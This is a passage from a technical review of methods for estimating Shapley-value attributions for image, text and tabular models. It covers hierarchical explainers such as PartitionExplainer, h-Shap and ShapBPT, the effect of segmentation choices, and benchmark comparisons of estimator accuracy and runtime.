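| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 260,352 | 2,732 |
| 196 | 1.0 × 10^59 | 1.9 billion | about 29,000 |

The 196 patches now take about half a minute at 1,000 evaluations a second. Treating each pixel of the same image as a feature would require about 1.9 billion evaluations, so even quadratic growth makes attribution to single pixels impractical.

The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If each split removes only one player from the rest, the tree is d − 1 levels deep and the deepest groups have 2^(d−1) contexts. The total is 2^d evaluations, the same as for exact Shapley values. This happens on a small scale in the ReLU example, where every possible tree first separates one player from the other two and needs all eight coalitions.

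### How PartitionExplainer spends its budget

The SHAP library implements this idea in PartitionExplainer. For images, it can repeatedly halve the picture along its longer side. Its default budget is 500 evaluations, far fewer than a full tree needs for most images, so it explores only part of the tree. ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, uses PartitionExplainer by default.

According to SHAP's source code, the explainer works as follows.

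1. It evaluates the empty and full coalitions and puts the whole input in a queue.
2. It takes from the queue the group and context with the largest priority. The priority is the absolute change in output from adding the group in that context, multiplied by the weight of the context.
3. It splits that group, using two evaluations. Each half goes back into the queue twice, once with the other half absent and once with it present, at half the previous weight.
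4. When the budget runs out, each group left in the queue keeps its weighted change in output as credit, and the explainer divides this credit equally among the features in the group.

The attributions satisfy efficiency at any budget, because each split divides existing credit without adding any. Every pixel in a region that the explainer never split gets the same value, so the region looks like a flat block in a heat map, even though the pixels' true values may be very different.

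This search can miss groups whose members cancel each other. In the ReLU example, suppose the tree first separates a from {b, c}. Four evaluations show that {b, c} changes the output by 0, whether or not a is present. The group therefore gets the lowest possible priority, and stopping here assigns 2 to a and 0 to both b and c. In such a small game, {b, c} would be split next anyway, but in a large image, hundreds of other regions could come first, and a region with strong positive and negative parts would appear blank.

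After the first two evaluations, the default budget allows 249 splits. Dividing the image evenly into 16 regions takes 85 splits, and dividing it into 32 takes 341. Following only one branch through all of its contexts still takes 255 splits to reach a region 1/256 the size of the image. To locate an object that small within the budget, the explainer has to leave the branch unsplit in some contexts, and it spreads the credit from those contexts over a larger area.

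With a large enough budget, the estimates reach the exact values for the chosen tree, but these can still differ from the Shapley values. In the ReLU example, eight evaluations give 2, 3/4 and −3/4, with a squared error of 1/24. Those eight evaluations cover every coalition, so the ordinary Shapley formula would give the exact Shapley values from the same outputs. The explainer uses randomness only to break ties, so repeating the run would not reveal the difference.

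### h-Shap: following only the relevant regions

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) proposes h-Shap, a faster search for cases where the network only needs to find one instance of something. It divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 evaluations. It keeps only the quadrants whose values are above a threshold and divides those in the same way, until the regions reach a chosen minimum size. The pixels in the remaining regions share the credit equally, and all other pixels get 0.

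h-Shap needs few evaluations because, unlike PartitionExplainer, it tests each region in only one context, with everything outside the region masked. If k of the n smallest regions are relevant, it needs at most 16k log₄ n evaluations. For one relevant cell in an 8 by 8 grid, the maximum is 48, compared with 2,732 evaluations for the full binary hierarchy.

Teneggi and colleagues prove that the result equals the exact Shapley values if the network outputs 1 when at least one relevant feature is present and 0 otherwise. Under this strong assumption, each of the k relevant features has the Shapley value 1/k, and a region has a positive value exactly when it contains at least one of them. If the smallest regions contain s pixels instead of one, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact values is still at least 1/√s. For 4 by 4 regions, this guarantees a similarity of only 0.25, although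 the similarity is higher if relevant pixels fill the regions.

No realistic image classifier satisfies the assumption for single pixels, because one pixel of a blood cell isn't enough to recognise the cell. Teneggi and colleagues found that their maps failed once regions were much smaller than the object, for example 5 by 5 pixels for a cell. Objects that cross the border between two quadrants can cause a similar failure. If the network needs both halves of a cell to recognise it, each quadrant has the value 1/2, so h-Shap subdivides both. But the other quadrant is masked while each one is searched, so the output is always 0 and the search ends without finding the cell. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the results.

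They tested h-Shap on three tasks chosen to fit the assumption:

- Synthetic images of 100 by 120 pixels, where the network had to detect whether any of the shapes was a cross. They explained 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
- Blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, where it had to detect at least one malaria parasite at a particular stage. They explained 112 images.
- Street scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels, where it had to detect a green traffic light. They explained 300 images.

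The networks' accuracy was above 99 per cent on the first two tasks and about 95 per cent on the third. Teneggi and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with the true positions of the objects using the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted pixels that are correct with the share of object pixels found. On all three tasks, h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley-based methods, including PartitionExplainer, and took a tenth to a hundredth of the time. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, was faster but less accurate.

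An F1 score measures how well a method locates objects. It reflects how accurately the method estimates Shapley values only if the network behaves like an "or". The tests therefore support h-Shap for detecting a cell or a traffic light, but they provide little evidence about a network that weighs several parts of an image against each other. In the ReLU example with the groups {a} and {b, c}, the same search would discard {b, c} at the first step.

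### Trees that follow the image

Halving an image ignores its content, so the borders of objects rarely coincide with the borders of regions. Rashid and colleagues build the tree from the image instead. Their method, ShapBPT, starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest score, where

score = squared colour range × area × √perimeter,

all measured on the merged region. The final merge produces the whole image, and reading the merges in reverse gives a binary tree. Including the area keeps the tree roughly balanced, which is essential because of the exponential cost of unbalanced trees. ShapBPT then spends its budget in essentially the same way as PartitionExplainer.

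One experiment replaces the network with a formula in which v(S) is the fraction of the object's pixels that S contains. This game has no interactions, so Owen and Shapley values are the same for every tree. Each region's total is also exact, whether or not it has been split. At a limited budget, all the error therefore comes from unsplit regions that contain both object and background pixels, because the method spreads each region's credit evenly over its pixels. A tree that follows the object's outline produces fewer such regions. On 574 photographs, ShapBPT matched the outlines better than the halving tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000. In a further test with budgets from 100 to 2,000, the halving tree needed a much larger budget to achieve similar results.

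This experiment isolates the benefit of better borders, but it can't show how far a tree's values are from the Shapley values when there are interactions. Rashid and colleagues also explained real networks, including a convolutional network on 574 photographs and two vision transformers on about 600 each. Two of their four scores measure how the output changes when pixels are added or removed in order of attribution, and the other two measure overlap with the object's outline. ShapBPT did better than halving on most scores, although halving was slightly ahead on the test that adds pixels to the convolutional network's input.

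The overlap scores favour ShapBPT to some extent, because its regions follow borders in the image and don't depend on the network. If the network recognised a boat partly by the water around it, a map that covered only the boat would score well and still be wrong. Rashid and colleagues accept that networks may use evidence other than the object, but argue that this affects all methods equally. That seems doubtful, because only some of the methods use the object's edges to form their regions.

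The colour term in the merging score accounts for much of the overlap. In a test on 100 images with a budget of 100, removing the colour term lowered the best overlap by 24 per cent, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by 4 per cent.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four images. ShapBPT came first in 51 per cent of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 per cent, and the halving tree in 6 per cent. Only the difference between ShapBPT and the halving tree was clearly significant. The students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clean maps, which suggests that people would use them but doesn't show that they are accurate.

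Segmentation networks such as Segment Anything might produce better regions, but their masks can overlap and don't form a hierarchy. The Explain Any Concept method uses these masks as a flat set of players, so it cannot divide a mask further if the segmentation missed an important detail.

### How much the choice of groups matters

Most experiments on this question use LIME, an older explanation method. Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a weighted linear function to the network's outputs on masked inputs, but it uses different weights and its coefficients aren't Shapley values. The results are relevant to Shapley attributions because both methods depend on how the input is divided into regions.

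*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold et al., 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the areas marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. The areas found using Quickshift, the usual choice for LIME, agreed least with those that people had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that adding noise to an image can change its superpixels, and therefore the areas that appear relevant.

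*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They explained one network using different regions, including the boxes that text recognition software drew around text. In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. The insertion score is high if the output rises quickly as the top-ranked regions are revealed, and the deletion score is low if it falls quickly as they are masked.

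| Regions | Consistency | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The number of regions probably explains part of the difference in consistency. A 4 by 4 grid has 16 players, so a given number of network evaluations yields more precise estimates of their effects than it would for 300 or more players. Adding one background region to the text boxes reduced the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, which the number of regions can't explain. A more likely reason is that masking the background blacks out most of the page, which changes the network's output for every combination of boxes.

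The text boxes also showed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a known flaw of this dataset. Superpixels often hid this reliance. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method rather than a neutral first step.

Their results support both sides of the argument about grouping. Its defenders say that regions are the meaningful unit because nobody wants to know the effect of a single pixel, and here the meaningful regions did expose the flaw. Teneggi and colleagues likewise expect a coarse map to be more informative to an expert than exact values for pixels. Another argument, from SHAP's documentation, concerns correlated features. If they form one group, the group's total doesn't depend on how the network responds when some of them are masked and others kept. In the ReLU example, the total for {b, c} uses only coalitions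 that contain both or neither, but dividing that total between b and c requires coalitions that contain one without the other.

Critics say that the partition decides the result, and an apex game from Wiese's lectures shows how large the effect can be. In this game, a coalition has the value 1 if it contains the one strong player and at least one weak player, or all the weak players, and 0 otherwise. An image classifier would behave like this if it recognised a dog from its head plus any other patch, or from all the other patches together. With nine weak players, the strong player's Shapley value is 0.8, because it changes the output unless it enters first or last. The strong player's Owen value is 1/3 if the weak players form two groups, and 0 if they form one. Grouping all the other patches together would therefore give the head no credit, and using more model evaluations would make the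 estimate more precise without changing the value it approximates.

Someone who wants to hide a feature's importance could exploit this freedom. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a related effect in tabular data, where merging categories of race into broader ones lowered the average SHAP value of race in every case. The classifier was retrained each time, so the model changed as well as its explanation. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the regions themselves, which avoids poor automatic segmentation, but their expectations can then shape the result.

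A practical check is to explain the same input with two or three trees. When every branch has been fully explored, the values can differ only because of interactions among three or more players. In the ReLU example, the value of a then ranges from 1.75 to 2 and that of c from −0.75 to −0.5, so the signs are reliable but the exact sizes are not. In the apex game, the strong player's value can range from 0, if the first split separates it from all the weak players, to more than 0.99, if the tree removes the weak players one at a time. At a budget of 500, differences may also come from unexplored branches, and a larger budget would show which differences persist.

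## Experiments where the exact values are known

To measure the error of an estimate, we need the exact Shapley values. Researchers can compute them for games with few players, tree models and small networks, but not for large networks with many players. How much we can learn from a test about those large networks depends on where its exact values came from.

### Three sources of exact values

Enumeration works for a network of any size, as long as there are few players. A game with 16 players has 65,536 coalitions, which take about a minute to evaluate at 1,000 a second. Researchers store the outputs and can then run an estimator thousands of times using the stored values. Such tests use real networks, but the players have to be coarse, for example sixteenths of an image.

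For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact interventional values quickly, even with more than 100 features. Tests on trees can therefore show how approximation errors behave when there are many features, although they are not direct evidence about neural networks.

VeriSHAP, a method for certified computation, has produced exact values for ordinary networks with up to 25 features and for one image network with 64 superpixels, but all of these networks were small. Boetius and colleagues argue that such values are needed because results on toy-sized networks or tree models may not generalise to real networks.

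If the exact values can't be computed, researchers can use a very long run of a consistent estimator as the reference. The reference's own error is the same in every comparison, so it looks like bias in the estimator being tested. If the reference used 100 times as many coalitions as each tested run, it would add about 1 per cent of a tested run's variance to the measured squared error.

### Bias and variance on a census prediction

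An early experiment by Covert and Lee used a reference of this last kind. They took one prediction of a person's income from a census dataset, ran the original and the unbiased KernelSHAP 250 times each, and split the squared error into bias and variance. Most of the error in both versions came from variance. The original had almost no bias and a much lower variance, so it was more accurate. Tests on more predictions and two other datasets gave the same result.

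The unbiased version's measured bias was larger than the original's, although its true bias is provably zero. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error. An average of 250 runs still has 1/250 of the variance of one run, so the measured squared bias is about 0.4 per cent of the variance even if there is no true bias. The version with the larger variance therefore appears more biased. For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out a real bias in the original below that level, but a bias so small would hardly affect the total error.

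Unbiasedness is of little use to someone who runs the estimator only once, because the error of a single run depends mostly on the variance. The original estimator has lower variance partly because its error depends only on the residuals of the linear fit.

A second reason is that adding a constant to every output can increase unbiased KernelSHAP's error. Adding 10 to the output for every coalition in the ReLU example doesn't change the Shapley values, because they depend only on differences between outputs. It doesn't change KernelSHAP's estimates either, because KernelSHAP subtracts v(none) from each value before fitting. Unbiased KernelSHAP instead multiplies each full value by a random vector and subtracts only the average effect of v(none), so its mean squared error rises from 11.8/m to about 752/m.

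This matters little when the model outputs a probability, which is at most 1, but it could make the estimates very inaccurate when the model predicts house prices. Subtracting v(none) first would fix it. Evaluating each coalition together with its complement would also fix it, because their vectors always add up to a column of ones, which makes the constant cancel.

### Errors at about 100 evaluations per player

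Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP against other estimators on eight games, using 30 randomly chosen predictions for each. Two of the games involve neural networks, and their exact values come from enumeration. In one, a vision transformer classifies photographs divided into a 4 by 4 grid, which gives 16 players. In the other, DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts whether a 14-token excerpt from a film review is positive. The remaining six games involve tree ensembles with 15 to 101 features, and TreeSHAP computes their exact values.

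The table shows the mean squared error on both networks and two of the tree games, in units of 10⁻⁵. The outputs have different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Vision transformer, 16 players | DistilBERT, 14 players | House prices (trees), 15 players | Breast cancer (trees), 30 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,705 | 1,440 | 1,722 | 2,281 |
| Random orders | 12 | 62 | 530 | 11 |
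| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 12 | 75 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 | 34 | 3.2 |
| PolySHAP, order three | 3.8 | 8.0 | 0.032 | 4.0 |
| Boosted trees, no correction | 4.6 | 36 | 3.3 | 42 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 30 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.051 | 0.42 |
| Fixed design | 53 | 160 | 0.18 | 0.064 |

On the vision transformer, Leverage SHAP has less than a third of the error of random orders, and RegressionMSR has about a twelfth. The error of random orders is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so they would need about 20,000 evaluations, almost a third of all the coalitions in the game, to match RegressionMSR.

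Unbiased KernelSHAP again does badly, even though this benchmark pairs the coalitions, which removes the effect of a constant. Its error is 3 times that of Leverage SHAP on the vision transformer, 10 times on DistilBERT, and almost 700 times on the breast cancer data. Leverage SHAP's regression has the largest advantage when the game is close to a plain sum, because it fits the additive part without noise. By this measure, the two networks are further from plain sums than the trees are.

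OddSHAP has the best average rank over the eight games (1.5), but six of them are tree games. On both networks, RegressionMSR has a lower mean error than OddSHAP, though on the vision transformer the difference is small and the medians are almost equal. Without RegressionMSR's correction step, the boosted trees have 12 times the error on DistilBERT and almost 5 times on the vision transformer.

A squared error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ is hard to interpret without knowing how large the attributions are. Rundel and colleagues divide the squared error by the sum of the squared exact values, and the square root of that ratio is the relative error. They also tested a 16-patch vision transformer from the same software library, shapiq. With 2,048 evaluations, the relative error was about 6 per cent for Leverage SHAP, 3 per cent for RegressionMSR and 13 per cent for random orders. At 6 per cent, a typical patch's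 estimate is off by 6 per cent of the size of a typical attribution. That is accurate enough to find the important patches, but the estimate for a patch with a value much smaller than average may still have the wrong sign.

### Why a fixed design suits trees and fails on networks

The last row of the table comes from the fractional factorial method, which evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that all interactions of order five or higher are zero. Its error is a fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's on the breast cancer data, but 15 to 20 times as large as Leverage SHAP's on the two networks, where even random orders give a smaller error.

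If the assumption is wrong, the design assigns part of the ignored interactions to the wrong players, as two complementary pairs did with the three-way interaction in the ReLU example. Repeating the design would return the same wrong values.

Tree ensembles come close to satisfying the assumption because tree depth limits how many features can interact. Each path through a tree of depth six tests at most six features, and the ensemble only sums its trees, so no interaction can involve more than six features. A transformer has no such limit, because each layer can combine information from all the patches.

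Fumagalli and colleagues checked this by estimating the Fourier coefficients of each game from 100,000 samples and adding up their squares by order. As expected, orders above the fifth contributed almost nothing for the trees, unlike for the two networks. The fixed method also has an optional correction for its bias, which takes extra samples. In the table's units, the correction reduced the error on the vision transformer from 53 to 6.8, but it raised the error on DistilBERT from 160 to 180 and made the estimates worse on most of the tree games.

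PolySHAP's results support the same conclusion. On the house price trees, adding all interactions of up to three players reduces the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about 1,000. On the two networks, the same terms do not reduce the error, even though there are enough evaluations to fit them. The remaining error must come mostly from interactions among more than three players, or else the benefit of the three-player terms is no larger than the noise from estimating several hundred of them.

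OddSHAP can select interactions of any order, and it improves on Leverage SHAP by a factor of 2.7 on the vision transformer and 1.7 on DistilBERT. On the six tree games, the factor ranges from 4 to almost 700. With 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every game, including the networks. But 10,000 evaluations cover 61 per cent of DistilBERT's coalitions, and there is little reason to sample at that budget when 6,384 more evaluations would give the exact answer.

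### Accuracy from 256 to 8,192 evaluations

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG, which chooses each pair of coalitions based on earlier results, on 15 games with 30 predictions each. In four games, the predictions being explained come from image and text networks: DistilBERT, the image classifiers ResNet18 and DINOv2, and a vision transformer. In six, they come from TabPFN-3, a neural network for tabular data, and in the other five from tree ensembles.

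The table shows the relative error on the vision transformer with 16 patches, as a geometric mean over the 30 images.

| Method | 256 evaluations | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 40% | 19% | 13% | 6.5% |
| KernelSHAP, without pairs | 36% | 16% | 11% | 4.1% |
| Leverage SHAP | 22% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| RegressionMSR | 18% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| OddSHAP | 18% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
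| ShapleyOG | 16% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

With 256 evaluations, or 16 per player, no method has an error below 16 per cent. The better surrogates become more accurate than the other methods only as the budget grows. Sampling random orders takes four times as many evaluations to halve the error, as the theory predicts, while ShapleyOG's error falls to a quarter with the same fourfold increase, from 256 to 1,024 evaluations.

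Averaged over the games, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget. It needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the next best method, for the same accuracy. It ranked first on all five tree games at every budget. All the cases where it did not rank first were on networks:

- On DistilBERT, ShapleyOG and RegressionMSR were about equally accurate, and RegressionMSR was slightly ahead at 1,024 and 2,048 evaluations.
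- On DINOv2, RegressionMSR was more accurate at 256 and at 8,192 evaluations.
- On four of the six TabPFN games, OddSHAP ranked first at 8,192 evaluations.
- On the remaining one of those where it fell behind, which predicts the area burned by forest fires, Leverage SHAP had the lowest error at every budget.

Several of these losses occur at budgets that cover a quarter or half of all coalitions, where choosing coalitions well helps less and the result depends more on how well the surrogate predicts the missing values. In the forest fire game, however, ShapleyOG loses even at the smallest budgets. That game's value function removes the masked features from the data that TabPFN learns from as well as from the input, so each coalition in effect gives a newly trained model. Outputs may then vary too irregularly between coalitions for a flexible surrogate to predict them, which would explain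 why the simplest regression does best. Rundel and colleagues leave open which properties of a game cause ShapleyOG to fall behind.

Leverage SHAP beat KernelSHAP in every game at every budget. At 2,048 evaluations, KernelSHAP's squared error was 1.7 to 3.6 times Leverage SHAP's on the four image and text networks, and up to 36 times on the trees. This KernelSHAP didn't use complementary pairs, so the gap reflects both pairing and the sampling weights. The SHAP library adds the complements of most coalitions it samples, so its users can expect a smaller gap. Fumagalli and colleagues found that pairing helped OddSHAP in every game they tested, at budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, although in theory it can increase the error.

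Without pairs, KernelSHAP at 2,048 evaluations was more accurate than random orders on all ten networks, which have 13 to 20 players, but less accurate on all five tree games, which have 64 to 111. This is probably because every interaction in the game adds noise to every player's estimate in a regression, while a player's estimate from random orders is affected only by the interactions that involve that player. Games with more players have more interactions that a given player has no part in.

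RegressionMSR's accuracy varies far more between games than Leverage SHAP's. In the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, RegressionMSR's error was 1/26 of Leverage SHAP's on the house price trees and 9 times as large on the breast cancer trees. On data about crime in American communities, which has 101 features, Fumagalli and colleagues found RegressionMSR slightly more accurate than Leverage SHAP with 11,126 evaluations, but Rundel and colleagues found its squared error 11 times as large with 8,192. The two teams explained different tree models and used different software to fit the boosted trees inside RegressionMSR, so its accuracy may depend on settings that most users would not change.

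### When the estimator itself takes too long

Evaluation counts exclude the time an estimator spends on its own calculations. This time is short for Leverage SHAP and random orders, but longer for OddSHAP and RegressionMSR because they fit boosted trees. Even so, Fumagalli and colleagues found that OddSHAP kept its lead when they assumed each evaluation took only a thousandth of a second.

ShapleyOG spends much more time choosing coalitions. On the DINOv2 game, its calculations took 41 seconds for 2,048 evaluations and 6 minutes for 8,192. With 111 players, they took about 1.5 minutes and 15 minutes, respectively. On the crime data, its predecessor ShaplEIG needed 18 hours of calculation for 2,048 evaluations, while ShapleyOG needed less than a minute and had similar accuracy.

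Rundel and colleagues compared the methods at equal total time. If an evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is ahead of every other method.

The DINOv2 game shows why the better method changes between these two speeds. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, ShapleyOG needs 61 seconds for 2,048 evaluations and has a relative error of 2.5 per cent. Its own calculations take two thirds of that time. In the same 61 seconds, OddSHAP could make 4,096 evaluations and have 20 seconds left to fit its surrogate, for an error of 1.8 per cent. At 0.1 seconds per evaluation, ShapleyOG takes 246 seconds for the same 2,048 evaluations. OddSHAP could make at most 2,460 evaluations in that time, which would leave its error at about 2.9 per cent. For this game, the two methods are about equal when an evaluation takes 0.05 seconds.

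At 1,000 forward passes a second, evaluating a coalition takes 0.001 seconds with a single baseline, which makes ShapleyOG a poor choice. With 200 background samples, it takes 0.2 seconds, and ShapleyOG becomes worthwhile.

The comparison assumes that every method evaluates coalitions at the same speed. Graphics processors reach full speed by processing many inputs at once, and a method that fixes its coalitions in advance can have all 2,048 evaluated together. ShapleyOG's published algorithm evaluates each pair before it selects the next, which would be slower there. But earlier outputs affect its choices only when it re-estimates the βⱼ of its Gaussian process, and after the start it does this only at powers of two. It could therefore select all the pairs up to the next re-estimation and then evaluate them together. On the DINOv2 game, the 2,014 evaluations after the initial 34 would then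 form six batches.

### What certified values can test

No network in either benchmark has more than 20 players. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP to evaluate estimators on networks with more players than earlier tests could handle. They conclude that certified computation complements the estimators when a user needs high accuracy.

A certified reference is most useful when the upper and lower bounds meet. For a network with 30 features, VeriSHAP took about five minutes to find every value to within 1 per cent of the output. If v(no players) is close to zero, the average value with 30 features is about 3 per cent of the output, so the bounds allow an error of up to 30 per cent of an average value. Such a reference can't distinguish between estimators with errors of 3 and 6 per cent of an average value. An estimate outside the bounds is still provably wrong, by at least its distance from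 the nearer bound.

The larger games with exact certified values are also not typical. VeriSHAP finishes early when the output is constant over large sets of coalitions, as happened with the handwritten digit on a black background. Many players in such a game are dummies. Sampling random orders gives a dummy exactly zero every time, whereas a regression on a sample of coalitions usually gives it a small nonzero value. Boosted trees also have an advantage, because they need few splits to represent a function that is constant over large regions. A ranking of estimators on these games might not hold for a network that responds to every part of the input.

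### How far the results carry over

In the benchmark by Rundel and colleagues, every network has at most 20 players and every tree ensemble has at least 64, so we can't tell whether ShapleyOG's perfect record on the tree games is due to the trees or to the number of players. The benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues includes one tree ensemble of similar size to the networks, trained on house-price data with 15 features. On that ensemble, OddSHAP reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of several hundred. When Rundel and colleagues explained TabPFN on real-estate data, also with 15 features, and used a slightly larger budget, the reduction was less than sixfold. The masking also differs, but this is the closest available comparison between a tree ensemble and a network, and it suggests that the large gains come from the trees.

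The type of data also matters. The next table compares games at similar budgets per player, using Leverage SHAP because it has no settings that favour a particular kind of model.

| Games | Players | Evaluations per player | Relative error of Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four image and text networks | 14 to 16 | 16 to 18 | 14% to 26% |
| TabPFN, except forest fires | 14 to 20 | 13 to 18 | 4% to 13% |
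| TabPFN, forest fires | 13 | 20 | 29% |
| Five tree ensembles | 64 to 111 | 12 to 20 | 3% to 6% |

Although TabPFN is a neural network, most of its games resemble the tree games more than the image and text games. A column in a table often has an effect by itself, whereas an image patch or a word may mean little without the others. Results on tabular data may therefore be a reasonable guide for networks that process tables, but they overstate how well the approximations work for images and text.

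Fumagalli and colleagues used about 100 evaluations per player, which would be 19,600 for an image with 196 patches. SHAP's default for that image is 2,440, or about 12 per player. With Leverage SHAP, the image and text networks already have errors of 14 to 26 per cent at 16 to 18 evaluations per player, so the much smaller errors at 100 per player aren't what a user gets by default.

Even at the same budget per player, small games may be easier for surrogates. The 1,440 evaluations for DistilBERT cover 9 per cent of its coalitions. If they were spread evenly, an unevaluated coalition would have on average 1.2 evaluated neighbours, meaning coalitions that differ from it by one token. With 196 patches and 19,600 evaluations, a medium-sized coalition would have almost none. Boosted trees and Gaussian processes predict missing values from similar coalitions, so their lead over Leverage SHAP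 could shrink on a large network. A linear regression depends less on close neighbours because it estimates only one number per player.

The best-supported finding is that paired regression is more accurate than random orders. Leverage SHAP had lower error than random orders in every game of both benchmarks, which covered networks and trees with 13 to 111 players. At about 100 evaluations per player, its squared error was 3 to 16 times smaller. The factor was 3.4 for the vision transformer, at the bottom of that range, and 8 for DistilBERT, the second largest of the eight games. The ranking among OddSHAP, RegressionMSR and ShapleyOG changes from game to game, and on the image and text networks they mostly differ less from each other than any of them does from random orders.

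## Measurements on full-size networks where the exact values are unknown

A vision transformer usually divides an image into 196 patches, and a restaurant review can have several hundred tokens. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for ordinary networks with that many players. Researchers instead measure how much the estimates vary between repeated runs, how close the estimates from a short run are to those from a very long one, or how the output changes when they mask the players with the highest values. An estimate can do well on any of these measures and still be far from the exact values.

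### Agreement between repeated runs

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained how BERT, a small language model, classified 500 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Each token was a player. They used the Captum library to run every method with five random seeds, then compared the runs with one another.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by two top-five lists | Mean squared difference | Seconds per review |
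|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.01 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.01 | 184 |

With 25 coalitions, two top-five lists had only 0.4 tokens in common on average, about what we'd expect from picking five tokens at random from a text of 60. Yet the mean squared difference between these runs rounded to zero, probably because there are fewer coalitions than tokens, so the regression has no unique solution. If the software then picks the solution closest to equal shares, every run returns small, similar values in an almost random order. The large difference at 200 coalitions probably arises because many reviews have roughly 200 tokens. The regression then only just has a unique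 solution, and a slightly different sample can change it a great deal.

Random orders agreed best over the whole ranking, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions agreed slightly better on the top five and took a third less time. Many tokens in a review have almost no effect, and KernelSHAP's regression scatters their values more than random orders do, which lowers the rank correlation without changing the top of the list much. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two methods had nearly the same rank correlation (0.76 for KernelSHAP and 0.75 for random orders). Agreement fell as texts got longer, and Yang and colleagues saw a marked decline even at 20 tokens.

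Two runs usually correlate less with each other than with the exact values, because both contain noise. If their errors are independent and average to zero, a correlation of r between runs implies a correlation of about √r with the exact values. The correlation of 0.37 between runs with 2,000 coalitions then implies about 0.61 with the exact values, and the 0.84 between runs with random orders implies about 0.92. The rule is only approximate for rank correlations, and it fails when the estimates are biased, as they are with 25 coalitions.

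The choice of measure can also hide instability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs on models for tabular data. The distance between two sets of attributions exceeded a threshold in 0 per cent of comparisons, after rounding. On a credit dataset, however, the top three features differed by more than the corresponding threshold in 10 to 65 per cent of comparisons. When several features have similar values, a small error can reorder them. For one transformer, even the top feature was unstable over five runs. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee a stable top three, so a user who reports only those features needs to measure how stable the list is.

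Repeated runs cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Chen and colleagues describe two methods, L-Shapley and C-Shapley, that consider only coalitions of neighbouring players. With small neighbourhoods, these methods return the same biased answer every time. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to predict each token's Shapley value directly, in under 50 milliseconds per text. Once trained, this network is perfectly stable because it involves no sampling, but it can repeat the same mistake on every run. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets where SHAP's output was almost deterministic.

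### Random orders on a convolutional network

Mitchell and colleagues measured how much Shapley estimates varied between runs on ResNet50, a convolutional network for photographs. They divided each of eight images into 256 tiles, masked tiles with black, and explained the log-odds of the predicted class. For each way of choosing orders, they did 25 runs of 100 orders each. They had no exact values, so they measured each run's distance from the mean of the 25 runs.

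The Sobol design, which spreads the orders evenly, had the lowest estimated error on all eight images. The other designs generally had less scatter than independent random orders, but kernel herding, Bayesian quadrature and the orthogonal design were not clearly better than pairing each order with its reverse. On boosted trees, where exact values were available, pairing each order with its reverse did better than the Sobol design on four of six datasets.

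This reversal may mean that the Sobol design suits image networks. It could also arise if the Sobol runs shared an error, because their mean would contain it too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design is unbiased because it samples every order with equal probability, but the image experiment can't test this. Eight images are also too few to show how the result varies between photographs.

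### Very long runs as references

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) compares KernelSHAP estimates from 512 samples with a reference from KernelSHAP with 1 million samples, which has about 1/2,000 of the variance. Measured against this reference, a network trained on many of the noisy estimates was more accurate than the estimates were, because their noise partly averaged out across the training examples.

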